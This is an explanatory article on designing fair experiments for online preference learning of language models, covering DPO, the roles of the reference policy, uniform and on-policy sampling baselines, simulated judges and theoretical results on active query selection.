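# Choosing baselines and designing fair experiments for online preference learning

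## What does an experiment in online preference learning compare?

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A judge reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the winner. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In offline preference learning, researchers have all the comparisons before training begins. In online preference learning, they collect comparisons during training, on responses they choose as the model changes. Many papers call this online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

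Online preference learning, unlike offline training, involves choosing which responses to label. Labels cost money, so papers in this field compare methods by how much a model improves for a given number of labels, called the label budget. A typical experiment trains the same starting model twice, once with a new way of choosing comparisons and once with a simple one, the baseline. A judge then compares the two resulting models' responses to new prompts, and a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response wins. Two common baselines are choosing what to label at random and drawing responses from the starting model. How much a win over either baseline means depends on what else differed between the two sides, or conditions, of the experiment.

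### One round of the loop

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure as a short algorithm. The numbers here come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of the same kind of loop. Both papers use the field's term for the model in training, "policy", because the model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

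1. The algorithm draws a batch of prompts from a fixed pool: 64 at a time, out of 200,000.
2. The current policy, meaning the model as it stands in that round, writes several responses to each prompt. With sixteen responses per prompt, this candidate pool holds 120 possible pairs.
3. A selection rule picks the pair that goes to the judge. The prompt and the two chosen responses form a query.
4. The judge returns a label: which response is better.
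5. An optimiser changes the policy's weights in the light of the labels, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

Because of the last step, two conditions that start from identical weights soon have different responses to choose from. A small early difference in selection changes the data in every later round, so researchers cannot collect one set of labels for both conditions.

### From a label to an update

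Most algorithms rest on a model of how labels arise. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The label becomes more predictable as the gap in reward between the two responses grows. With no gap, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is one and a 95% chance when it is three. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

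Training then looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward without drifting far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The best policy under this objective has an exact form,

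$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the optimum is the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against a rival by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. So $\beta$ is no minor setting.

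Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, runs this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, yields a loss that contains no separate reward model:

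$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss falls when the policy raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference policy, by more than it raises the loser's. The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ acts as an implicit reward, and Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by how wrongly this reward orders the pair. The weight is about 0.05 for a pair ordered correctly by a margin of three and 0.95 for a pair ordered wrongly by the same margin. Because the policy learns more from some pairs than others, active selection chooses queries by a score such as uncertainty, in the hope of identifying the more informative pairs before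 requesting their labels.

Some online algorithms don't use DPO. Asghari and colleagues fit an explicit reward model and train the policy by reinforcement learning, using the model's output as the reward. They report that the versions they tried without a reward model were not competitive.

### The two jobs of the reference policy

The reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and it can have two separate roles. It appears in the denominators of the DPO loss, which regularises the policy by penalising movement away from the reference. It may also generate the responses that the judge compares. In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues it has both roles, since they draw the two responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and then minimise the loss against the same $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Where a public dataset came from a model they could not obtain, they first fitted a substitute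 reference policy to the preferred responses, to narrow the gap between the model that generated the data and the model in the loss.

The DPO loss does not require the sampler to match the reference policy. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) define DPO with two samplers, one for each response in the pair, which can change while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. In online AI feedback, described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes both responses, while the denominators in the loss keep the old reference policy. Asghari and colleagues instead change the reference, using a penalty that ties the policy to a running average of its own past weights. The starting model writes the responses in one of their conditions and is the opponent in all their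 win rates.

An experiment that "replaces the reference policy" may therefore have changed the anchor, the source of responses, or both. The anchor can also affect which pairs a selection rule selects. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) samples eight responses to each instruction from the previous round's policy and predicts their rewards from the log-ratio between that policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A different anchor would change the predicted rewards for the same eight responses.

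### Five places where two algorithms can differ

Two online algorithms can differ in which prompts they query, which model generates the candidates, how they choose the pair, what they add to the loss, and how they update the policy. Readers can seldom tell from a method's name which of these it changes. The active method that Oh and colleagues test changes the choice of both prompts and pairs. It first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are most spread out, as measured by entropy, and then keeps the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. A helpful choice of prompts could cancel a harmful choice of pairs, and the method would then appear to have no effect. Shi and colleagues sort the variants of DPO into those that alter the objective and those that alter the sampler, but they note that one method, XPO, follows an iterative, online form of DPO and also adds an optimistic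 term to the objective. This term is an exploration bonus that pushes the policy towards responses about which little is known.

Asghari and colleagues' four conditions make a good worked example because their paper describes each one in enough detail to fill in the table.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts queried | whole pool, in random order | same | same | same |
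| Model that generates | starting model | latest retrained policy, renewed every 400 batches | current policy | current policy |
| Choice of pair | random | random | random two of sixteen | pair on which 100 reward estimates disagree most |
| Added to the policy update | nothing | nothing | small constant (the "affirmative nudge") | same constant |
| How the policy learns | once, after all labels are in | from scratch at each renewal | a little after every batch | a little after every batch |

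The offline and online columns differ in three rows: the generating model, the added constant and the manner of updating. Turning each change on or off gives eight possible algorithms, and this comparison covers only two of them. If the online condition wins, the reason may be the fresher responses, the constant, or both, and the two may help only when combined. Measuring the difference in win rate more precisely would not separate the effects of the three changes.

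Other pairs of columns are more informative. Periodic and offline training differ almost only in the source of the responses. The information-directed condition differs from the online one in how it chooses each pair of responses, and in a small change to the reward model's final layers that, according to Asghari and colleagues, did not help the other algorithms. They also plot online training without the constant, and its performance collapses partway through. The headline result, however, compares the outermost columns: information-directed training with fewer than 20,000 labels matches offline training with 200,000. That tenfold saving reflects all the differences between the two conditions, so it does not isolate the benefit of choosing better pairs.

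### Why the judge is usually a model

Oh and colleagues observe that large online studies typically use stand-ins for human judges in both training and evaluation. The main reason is cost. Dubois, Li and colleagues (*AlpacaFarm*, 2023) paid crowdworkers about \$300 per thousand comparisons, against \$6 for a simulated judge built from commercial language models. Cost matters more in online experiments than in offline ones because each condition and each repetition needs its own labels. An experiment with two selection rules, three repetitions of each and 10,000 labels per run needs 60,000 labels, which would cost \$18,000 from crowdworkers or \$360 from the simulated judge.

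Some studies use a reward model as the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of a human and always mark the higher-scoring response as better. Asghari and colleagues built their reward model on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted it to real human choices. They convert its scores for the two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability and draw the label at random from that. Their judge is deliberately far larger than the nine-billion-parameter policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a judge much larger than the learner mimics the complexity of human preferences, which the learner's network cannot capture.

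How the judge draws its labels matters a good deal for research on selection. A rule that seeks out near-ties gets perfectly consistent labels from a judge like that of Gao and colleagues, but nearly random ones from a judge that samples its labels. The same rule could therefore look excellent under the first judge and wasteful under the second.

Other studies prompt a language model to act as judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the model a text with two numbered candidates and asks it to write out its reasoning about their quality, then name the better one. The paper rescales the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" into a preference distribution.

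Such an experiment tests whether an algorithm can learn one stable set of preferences from few labels. There is decent evidence that its broad conclusions carry over to people. Dubois and colleagues trained several methods on simulated labels and again on human ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when they included only the models they had trained themselves. But those methods differed widely in quality, and all of them learned from labels on the starting model's responses. Dubois and colleagues did not compare two selection rules inside an online loop, where the expected differences are much smaller.

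Realistic label noise mattered too. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority as often as a held-out human did, but it was far more consistent than people. With this prompt as the annotator, the policies never showed over-optimisation, the point at which further training against a learned reward makes real quality worse. Best-of-1024 sampling, which generates 1,024 responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, also came out well ahead of reinforcement learning, but not with human data. Dubois and colleagues reproduced the human pattern by mixing thirteen simulated annotators and flipping a quarter of the labels. Even then, the suitable range for the KL weight $\beta$ differed from the range for human labels, so a value tuned on simulated labels does not transfer safely.

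Newer judges still have this problem. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models in conversation, then had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulator's estimates of the four models' strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 or more, but when it ranked the humans' own transcripts, it swapped the top two models, which were close in strength. On single trials, its rankings of those transcripts correlated with the person's at 0.22, and this fell to 0.11 when it held the conversations itself. People's agreement with their own ratings was 0.57. In the conversations it held itself, the simulator ranked the first-listed model best in 45% of trials and the last-listed in 7%, while people showed almost no order bias. Shuffling the order cancels this bias on average, but each affected label still carries less information about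 the responses. If the same model also decides the final win rate, its quirks affect both the labels and the evaluation.

Randomly flipping labels does not reproduce all the faults of human labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when someone had swapped their stated preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistency that was biased in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels averages out random flips but not this bias. A selection rule that picks uncertain queries might well collect more of these unreliable judgements than random selection would, and an experiment whose simulated judge has only random noise cannot detect this problem.

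## What do "uniform" and "reference-policy" sampling mean, and why are they the usual baselines?

The two common baselines are picking at random and drawing responses from the reference policy. But authors use "uniform", "random", "passive" and "on-policy" for several procedures, and sometimes use two of these names for the same one.

### Three meanings of "uniform"

Some authors use "uniform" to mean that every prompt has the same chance of selection. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines a "uniform learner" as an algorithm that draws prompts uniformly from a fixed set, fits a reward to the labels, and then answers each prompt with the response that has the highest estimated reward. This definition does not restrict how the algorithm picks the two responses, so a method with an elaborate rule for choosing pairs can still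 be a uniform learner. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of choosing responses, three of them active, and draws prompts uniformly in all four, so its results concern only the choice of responses.

Oh and colleagues use "random" to mean that every pair in the candidate pool has the same chance of being chosen. The active method they test also filters prompts, so their random condition is uniform over both prompts and pairs.

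In theoretical work, "uniform" can mean that every possible response is equally likely. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler that makes both of its draws this way. That is reasonable for a toy problem with a short list of responses, but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that make up a model's text), there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

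To connect their analysis with practice, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one that favours responses a trained model would plausibly write. They justify this by showing that errors on other responses hardly affect the policy's performance. Drawing two responses from the same policy then counts as "uniform" sampling, because neither draw is weighted beyond the policy's own probabilities. They sort existing algorithms by sampler on this basis. GSHF in the table is an iterative form of DPO with two variants.

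| Method | First response | Second response | Type of sampler, according to Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | reference policy | reference policy | uniform |
| On-policy DPO | current policy | current policy | uniform |
| Hybrid GSHF | current policy | reference policy | guided by the difference between the two policies |
| Online GSHF | best of K from the current policy | worst of K from the current policy | guided by reward |
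| Shi and colleagues' method, some pairs | current policy | current policy | uniform |
| Shi and colleagues' method, other pairs | current policy, pushed further from the reference | a midpoint between current and reference policy | guided by the difference between the two policies |

Standard DPO and on-policy DPO both count as uniform under this grouping, but an experiment on whether fresh responses help would compare them with each other. Shi and colleagues' proof for the uniform sampler requires every pair to have exactly the same probability, so it applies to standard and on-policy DPO only by analogy. Online GSHF scores every candidate before picking the best and worst, so it is a form of active selection.

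### Two meanings of "reference-policy sampling"

In the standard DPO recipe, the reference policy writes both responses, while in hybrid sampling the current policy writes one of them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the hybrid scheme under another name. By "greedy" they mean that they use the policy implied by the latest estimate of people's preferences without adding a bonus for uncertain responses, not that the model always writes its most probable response.

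Training starts from the reference policy, so reference-policy, hybrid and on-policy sampling are identical in the first round. They differ more as the policy moves away from the reference, and the KL weight $\beta$ limits how far it moves. Wu and colleagues show that, for rewards between zero and one, the best policy gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy. An experiment with a large $\beta$ or few updates may find no difference between reference-policy and on-policy sampling only because the two produced nearly the same responses.

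Dwaracherla and colleagues use "passive exploration" to mean drawing both responses from the language model, which they call standard practice. In their experiments this is reference-policy sampling, because the language model, Gemini Nano, never changes. Only a separate reward model learns, and the finished system generates many responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. If training also updated the language model, the same procedure would be on-policy sampling.

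### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy generates them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After some training, the current policy generates them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so B is now the most likely response. Each sampler produces the following queries.

| Sampler | A and B | A and C | B and C | Same response twice |
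|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over distinct pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Both from the reference policy | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Both from the current policy | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| One from each (hybrid) | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

When both responses come from one policy, the probability of drawing a given pair is twice the product of the two responses' probabilities, so A is paired with B with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. Response C appears in 67% of queries under uniform selection and in 18% under reference-policy sampling. If C is the best response, uniform selection will probably reveal this much sooner. If C is plainly bad, two thirds of the labels under uniform selection still go to comparisons that include it. Hybrid sampling uses more than half of its queries to compare A, the old favourite, with B, the new one.

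A query that shows the same response twice is wasted because the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the label cannot change the policy. In this example, reference-policy sampling would waste more than half of its labels this way. Long responses seldom match word for word, but short answers often do, and researchers then need a rule for duplicates. Dwaracherla and colleagues keep the first response and redraw the second until it differs. Under that rule, the probabilities in this example are 0.64 for A and B, 0.31 for A and C, and 0.05 for B and C. Redrawing both responses until they differ would give 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, which nearly doubles the share of the rarest pair.

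Removing duplicates from a larger pool has a much bigger effect. A pool of sixteen draws from the reference policy contains all three responses 79% of the time. After duplicates are removed, each remaining pair is equally likely to be picked, so 26% of queries compare B with C instead of 4%. A researcher who removes duplicates before picking a pair at random has therefore moved far from reference-policy sampling towards uniform sampling over the response set, perhaps without noticing.

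### A random pair from a pool is two fresh draws

If nobody removes duplicates, picking a random pair from a pool is exactly the same as asking the model for two responses and using both. The proof is short. Let a policy $\pi$ write $M$ responses $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ to a prompt, each independently of the others. A random rule picks two different positions $i$ and $j$ in this list, and its choice does not depend on the text. There are $M(M-1)$ ordered ways to pick them, all equally likely, so the probability that the query consists of response $a$ followed by response $b$ is

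$$\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\, P(Y_i = a,\; Y_j = b) \;=\; \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\, \pi(a)\,\pi(b) \;=\; \pi(a)\,\pi(b).$$

This is the probability of getting $a$ and then $b$ from two fresh draws. It doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a pool of two gives the same distribution of queries as a pool of a thousand. Always taking the first two responses would also give this distribution, because the result holds for any rule that chooses positions without using the text.

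Dwaracherla and colleagues note that passive exploration is a special case of their Boltzmann rule, reached as the temperature rises. The rule picks two of $N$ candidates, favouring those with higher predicted reward, and raising the temperature makes predicted reward matter less.

Selecting responses at random from a pool is the same as sampling from the policy that filled the pool. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the current policy fills the pool, so their random condition is on-policy sampling. Asghari and colleagues' online condition, which picks two of sixteen responses at random, is also on-policy sampling. If a paper lists random selection and on-policy sampling as separate baselines but uses the same policy and training for both, they are the same baseline run twice, and any difference between their results is noise between runs.

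The equivalence does not hold for an active rule, because its choice depends on what the responses are. The size of the pool therefore matters a great deal. For example, a rule that picks B and C whenever both are available gets them 4% of the time with two draws from the reference policy and 79% of the time with sixteen. The fourteen extra responses make no difference to the random condition, so they did not need to be generated for it.

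The proof covers one pair per pool, while Oh and colleagues' procedure allows several labelled pairs per prompt. Each pair on its own still looks like two fresh draws, but different pairs can share a response. Two different random pairs share one 24% of the time in a pool of sixteen responses and 80% of the time in a pool of four. Drawing fresh responses for each pair would give more variety for the same number of labels.

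The responses must also come from a single policy. If the reference policy and the current policy each generate eight of the sixteen responses, a random pair contains one response from each policy 53% of the time, two from the reference policy 23% of the time, and two from the current policy 23% of the time. A baseline described as "random" is then a mixture of three samplers.

### What each baseline isolates

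Because random selection and on-policy sampling are the same thing, the experimenter only has to choose which policy generates the responses and whether to use a score to select the pair. Combining these two choices gives four conditions.

| | Random pair | Pair picked by a score |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy writes the responses** | reference-policy sampling | active selection from a fixed source |
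| **Current policy writes the responses** | on-policy sampling | active selection from a changing source |

Comparing the two conditions within a row tests whether the selection score adds anything. Dwaracherla and colleagues run this test with a fixed source, and Oh and colleagues with a changing one, although their active method also filters prompts. Comparing the two conditions in the "random pair" column tests whether adapting the source of the responses during training helps.

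*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why it uses a random baseline for a method that trains on prompts where several judges disagree. The random condition takes the same number of prompts from the same eligible pool and does the same amount of preference training. The paper calls it "the minimum causal control", because preference training could improve the model whichever prompts it used. Sharing the pool is essential because, if researchers discard near-ties or garbled responses only in the active condition, they can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the disagreement score.

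A win over random selection doesn't show why the score helped. Prompts on which judges disagree may simply be harder. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes a further control, matched on initial reward, to separate disagreement from difficulty, but its pilot results include only the random comparison.

Many headline results, including that of Asghari and colleagues, compare reference-policy sampling with active selection from the current policy. This changes both the source of the responses and how pairs are selected, so it mixes the two effects. Adding an on-policy condition with random pairs separates the gain due to the source from the gain due to the score. Without the table's fourth condition, active selection from the reference policy, researchers still can't tell whether the score would help as much if the reference policy wrote the responses.

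### Why researchers use these baselines

Both baselines reflect common practice among developers when the first active methods for language models appeared. Das and colleagues write that most practical systems pick prompts uniformly from a pool and draw both responses from the supervised fine-tuned policy. Comparing a new method with this recipe shows whether it is worth the trouble of switching.

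Random selection also has nothing to tune, although the training that follows it does. Boltzmann selection needs a temperature and a number of candidates. Double Thompson sampling, Dwaracherla and colleagues' best method, draws two plausible reward functions at random and picks the response that each scores highest. It needs a model of uncertainty, a number of candidates and a limit on retries. A researcher can set any of these badly, or spend a long time setting them well.

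Random selection takes almost no computation. Oh and colleagues measured about 9 seconds per cycle of querying and updating with random selection, compared with 181 seconds with their active method. Reference-policy sampling saves effort by letting researchers generate and label all the responses before training starts, since the reference policy never changes. They can then reuse the same labels for every repetition and every setting of $\beta$.

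Selecting prompts uniformly also preserves the mix of prompts in the pool. If a tenth of the pool is coding questions, about a tenth of the labels will go to coding questions, and the training prompts will resemble test prompts from the same source. An active rule can change this mix. If it keeps the prompts with the most varied responses, it might select many requests for stories and few factual questions. The model's average win rate could then rise even as it got worse at factual questions.

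### Random sampling in the active-learning literature

The random baseline comes from research on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a person will label. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, calls random sampling "passive" learning and gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.810 when the labeled posts were those it was least certain about, and 0.730 when they were chosen at random. Settles plots accuracy against the number of labels and counts an active method as better if its curve lies above the random one for most or all of its length, which is a stricter test than comparing accuracy at a single number of labels.

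Settles also gives reasons for caution about active learning. Actively chosen examples are not a representative sample, and they suit the model used to choose them, so they may be less useful for training a different one. Some studies found that active learning needed more labels than random sampling. He suspects that publication bias may partly explain the good record of active methods, since researchers are less likely to publish failures.

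He warns that taking the highest-scoring examples for a batch generally does worse than taking a random batch, because the top examples tend to carry the same information. This applies directly to online preference learning, where algorithms usually choose queries in batches. *Baseline Methods for Active Learning*, which describes entries to a competition, also found a purely random strategy surprisingly effective and competitive with more complex ones.

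The older justification for random sampling carries over to prompts but not to responses. Baseball and hockey posts exist whether or not anyone trains a classifier, and a random sample of them resembles the posts the classifier will later label. The same is true of prompts. But responses come from the model being trained, so a random pair reflects only what that model tends to write. If the model writes an excellent response once in 10,000 attempts, random sampling will almost never send that response to the judge.

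### The random-query ablation of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, training simulated robots and Atari players from judgements of video clips one or two seconds long. Its algorithm kept three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and sent the judge the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. To test what this selection contributed, the paper included an ablation that picked pairs uniformly at random instead. The robot tasks were run five times with 700 labels per run and the Atari games three times with 5,500, all labelled by a program that knew the true reward.

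The paper reports that selecting queries by disagreement made performance worse "in some tasks". It does not claim that random queries are better overall, and its main experiments still use disagreement by default. The random-query results appear only as learning curves averaged over a few runs. Because the simulated judge always preferred the clip with the higher reward, the ablation can't show how either rule performs with inconsistent labels.

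Christiano and colleagues also tested an early method similar to reference-policy sampling, collecting all the queries at the beginning of training. It did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same rally endlessly. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. This evidence applies only loosely to language models, because a game-playing agent starts out acting at random and reaches few of the situations that matter later, whereas a supervised fine-tuned model already writes sensible answers.

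In another of their ablations, they replaced the three predictors with a single one, which left no disagreement to measure, so they had to pick queries at random as well. Comparing this single-predictor version with the random-query version isolates the benefit of having several predictors, while comparing it with the full algorithm mixes the effects of both changes.

Later experiments in simulated control differ on whether active selection helps. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation written to explain the mixed results of Christiano and colleagues, found that the benefit of active selection over random depends strongly on the environment and the task. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selection by disagreement helped with some robot-arm tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference to others. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a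 modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times larger than needed, but uniform selection achieved most of that performance without the pool.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that choosing queries by predictor disagreement beat choosing them at random in every setting it tried on one simulated running task, but the size of the gain depended on how many random labels training began with. The gain was clearest with 50 labels and smaller with 25 or 100. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few for the predictors' disagreement to mean much, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without any selection.

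## When does theory predict that the simple baselines lose?

The simple baselines provably lose on some problems, but theorists built each of these problems to expose a particular weakness. A proof is more relevant to an experiment whose prompts, rewards and settings closely resemble those of the constructed problem.

### A rare prompt that uniform selection misses

Das and colleagues prove that uniform prompt selection can fail when there are far fewer labels than prompts. In their problem, one of the $N$ prompts is "bad" and the rest are "good". Every prompt has the same two responses, $a$ and $a'$, and $a$ is always better.

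Rewards in this problem are linear. Each response to a prompt has a known list of features, such as the output of a language model without its last layer, and its reward is the sum of those features multiplied by unknown weights $\theta^*$. Labels depend only on $z$, the difference between the features of $a$ and those of $a'$. The proof uses these values:

$$\theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad z_{\text{good}} = (1, 0), \qquad z_{\text{bad}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

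Multiplying either difference by the weights gives $\alpha/2$, so $a$ is better by the same amount on every prompt. But labels on good prompts are informative only about the first weight.

1. The learner draws $T$ prompts uniformly. All of them are good with probability $(1 - 1/N)^T$.
2. On a good prompt, the judge prefers $a$ with probability $\sigma(\alpha/2)$. Setting $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$ makes this equal to $1 - 1/N$, so all $T$ labels favour $a$ with probability $(1 - 1/N)^T$.
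3. If both things happen, the learner has seen the same result $T$ times. Among weights no longer than $\theta^*$, those that fit best are $(\alpha, 0)$.
4. On the bad prompt, these weights predict a reward difference of $-\alpha/2$. The learner therefore chooses $a'$ and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward.

The probability of failure is at least $(1 - 1/N)^{2T}$, which is at least $1 - 2T/N$. With $N = 10{,}000$ prompts and $T = 100$ labels, the learner fails with probability at least 0.98, and the reward gap on the bad prompt is about 9.2. At that gap, the judge would prefer the better response 9,999 times in 10,000.

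A single correct label on the bad prompt would help, but a better way of choosing pairs would not, because each prompt has only one pair. The active method of Das and colleagues queries the prompt and pair whose feature difference the earlier labels constrain least, so in this problem it would reach the bad prompt by its second query. They prove that, in general, its worst-case gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, although the bound includes a factor that can be exponential in the problem's parameters.

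The theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. The learner gives the wrong response to one of the 10,000 prompts, and the gap averaged over all of them is about 0.0009, so a mean win rate would not show the error.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of prompts. If a share $f$ of the pool needs separate treatment, uniform selection misses the whole group with probability $(1-f)^T$. With 100 labels, this probability is 90% for a group making up 0.1% of the pool and less than 1% for a group making up 5%. With 10,000 labels, the chance of missing even the 0.1% group is about 1 in 22,000. A group large enough to move the average will therefore usually appear in a uniform sample. However, a real group may need hundreds of labels, while the group in the constructed example needs only one.

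An experiment that tests this advantage of active prompt selection needs more prompts than labels, and it needs a rare kind of prompt for which training on the common kinds leads to wrong predictions. It also needs to report results for the rare prompts separately. The theorem gives no reason to expect active selection to win on a pool of similar chat prompts.

### Convergence in fewer optimisation steps

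Shi and colleagues study how quickly gradient descent on the DPO loss converges under different samplers. For a pair of responses, they define the error as the true reward difference minus the difference in implicit reward. With $\hat{r}$ for the implicit reward, this equals

$$\delta(y, y') = \big[r(y) - \hat{r}(y)\big] - \big[r(y') - \hat{r}(y')\big].$$

Under uniform sampling, the size of this error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$ for every pair. Under the practical mixed sampler, which draws some pairs uniformly and others according to the difference between the current and reference policies, it is at most $0.611^{2^T - 1}$.

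| Steps | Error bound, uniform sampler | Error bound, mixed sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

The uniform bound takes 29 steps to reach the level that the mixed bound reaches in five. These are upper bounds, so uniform sampling might do better than its bound in practice. Shi and colleagues rule this out for one problem with three responses, whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1. On that problem, the largest error under uniform sampling shrinks by at most a constant factor per step close to the optimum.

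This large difference comes from a small change in how often each pair is sampled. The gradient for a pair is roughly its error multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.197 for a reward gap of one. Uniform sampling therefore corrects pairs with large reward gaps more slowly. An ideal mixed sampler draws pairs in inverse proportion to the slope, so a pair with a gap of one is drawn 1.27 times as often as a tie. All errors then shrink at the same rate, and a suitable learning rate removes nearly all of each error in one step, leaving a remainder proportional to the error's square. The true rewards are unknown, so the practical version uses implicit rewards instead.

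Such a mild reweighting matters so much only because everything else in the analysis is exact. The policy is tabular, with a separate parameter for every possible response, whereas a language model shares its weights across responses. The gradients are also exact, because each step uses the true preference probabilities for all pairs, as though the judge had labelled every pair infinitely often. $T$ therefore counts optimisation steps, and the result doesn't depend on the number of labels.

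The advantage is less certain when gradients are noisy, as they are when estimated from a limited number of labels. Shi and colleagues prove that their mixed samplers, with a rejection step added to the practical one, reduce the error to about 14 times the noise level. They don't prove that uniform sampling does worse, although it did in their simulations. In their language-model experiments, the mixed sampler's win rate on test prompts was only one or two points higher than that of on-policy DPO.

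*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more modest advantage for an "adversarial" sampler, which always trains on the pair with the largest error, as Shi and colleagues define it. When each sampler uses its best learning rate, the adversarial sampler needs, on average, fewer than half as many steps as uniform sampling to cut the root-mean-square error over all pairs to any given fraction of its starting value. This result also assumes a tabular policy and compares the samplers by number of steps.

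The adversarial sampler requires the true reward difference for each pair before choosing one, which is the information labels are supposed to provide. In practice, Huang and colleagues use scores from a reward model. If the same reward model is the judge, every candidate pair has in effect already been labeled, so the sampler saves training steps but not labels.

Selecting the pairs with the largest apparent errors also selects pairs that the reward model gets wrong. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. The apparent error was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. In practice, Huang and colleagues therefore score each pair by the size of the reward model's margin minus the size of the policy's margin, which gives this pair only 0.7. Their theorem covers only the original score.

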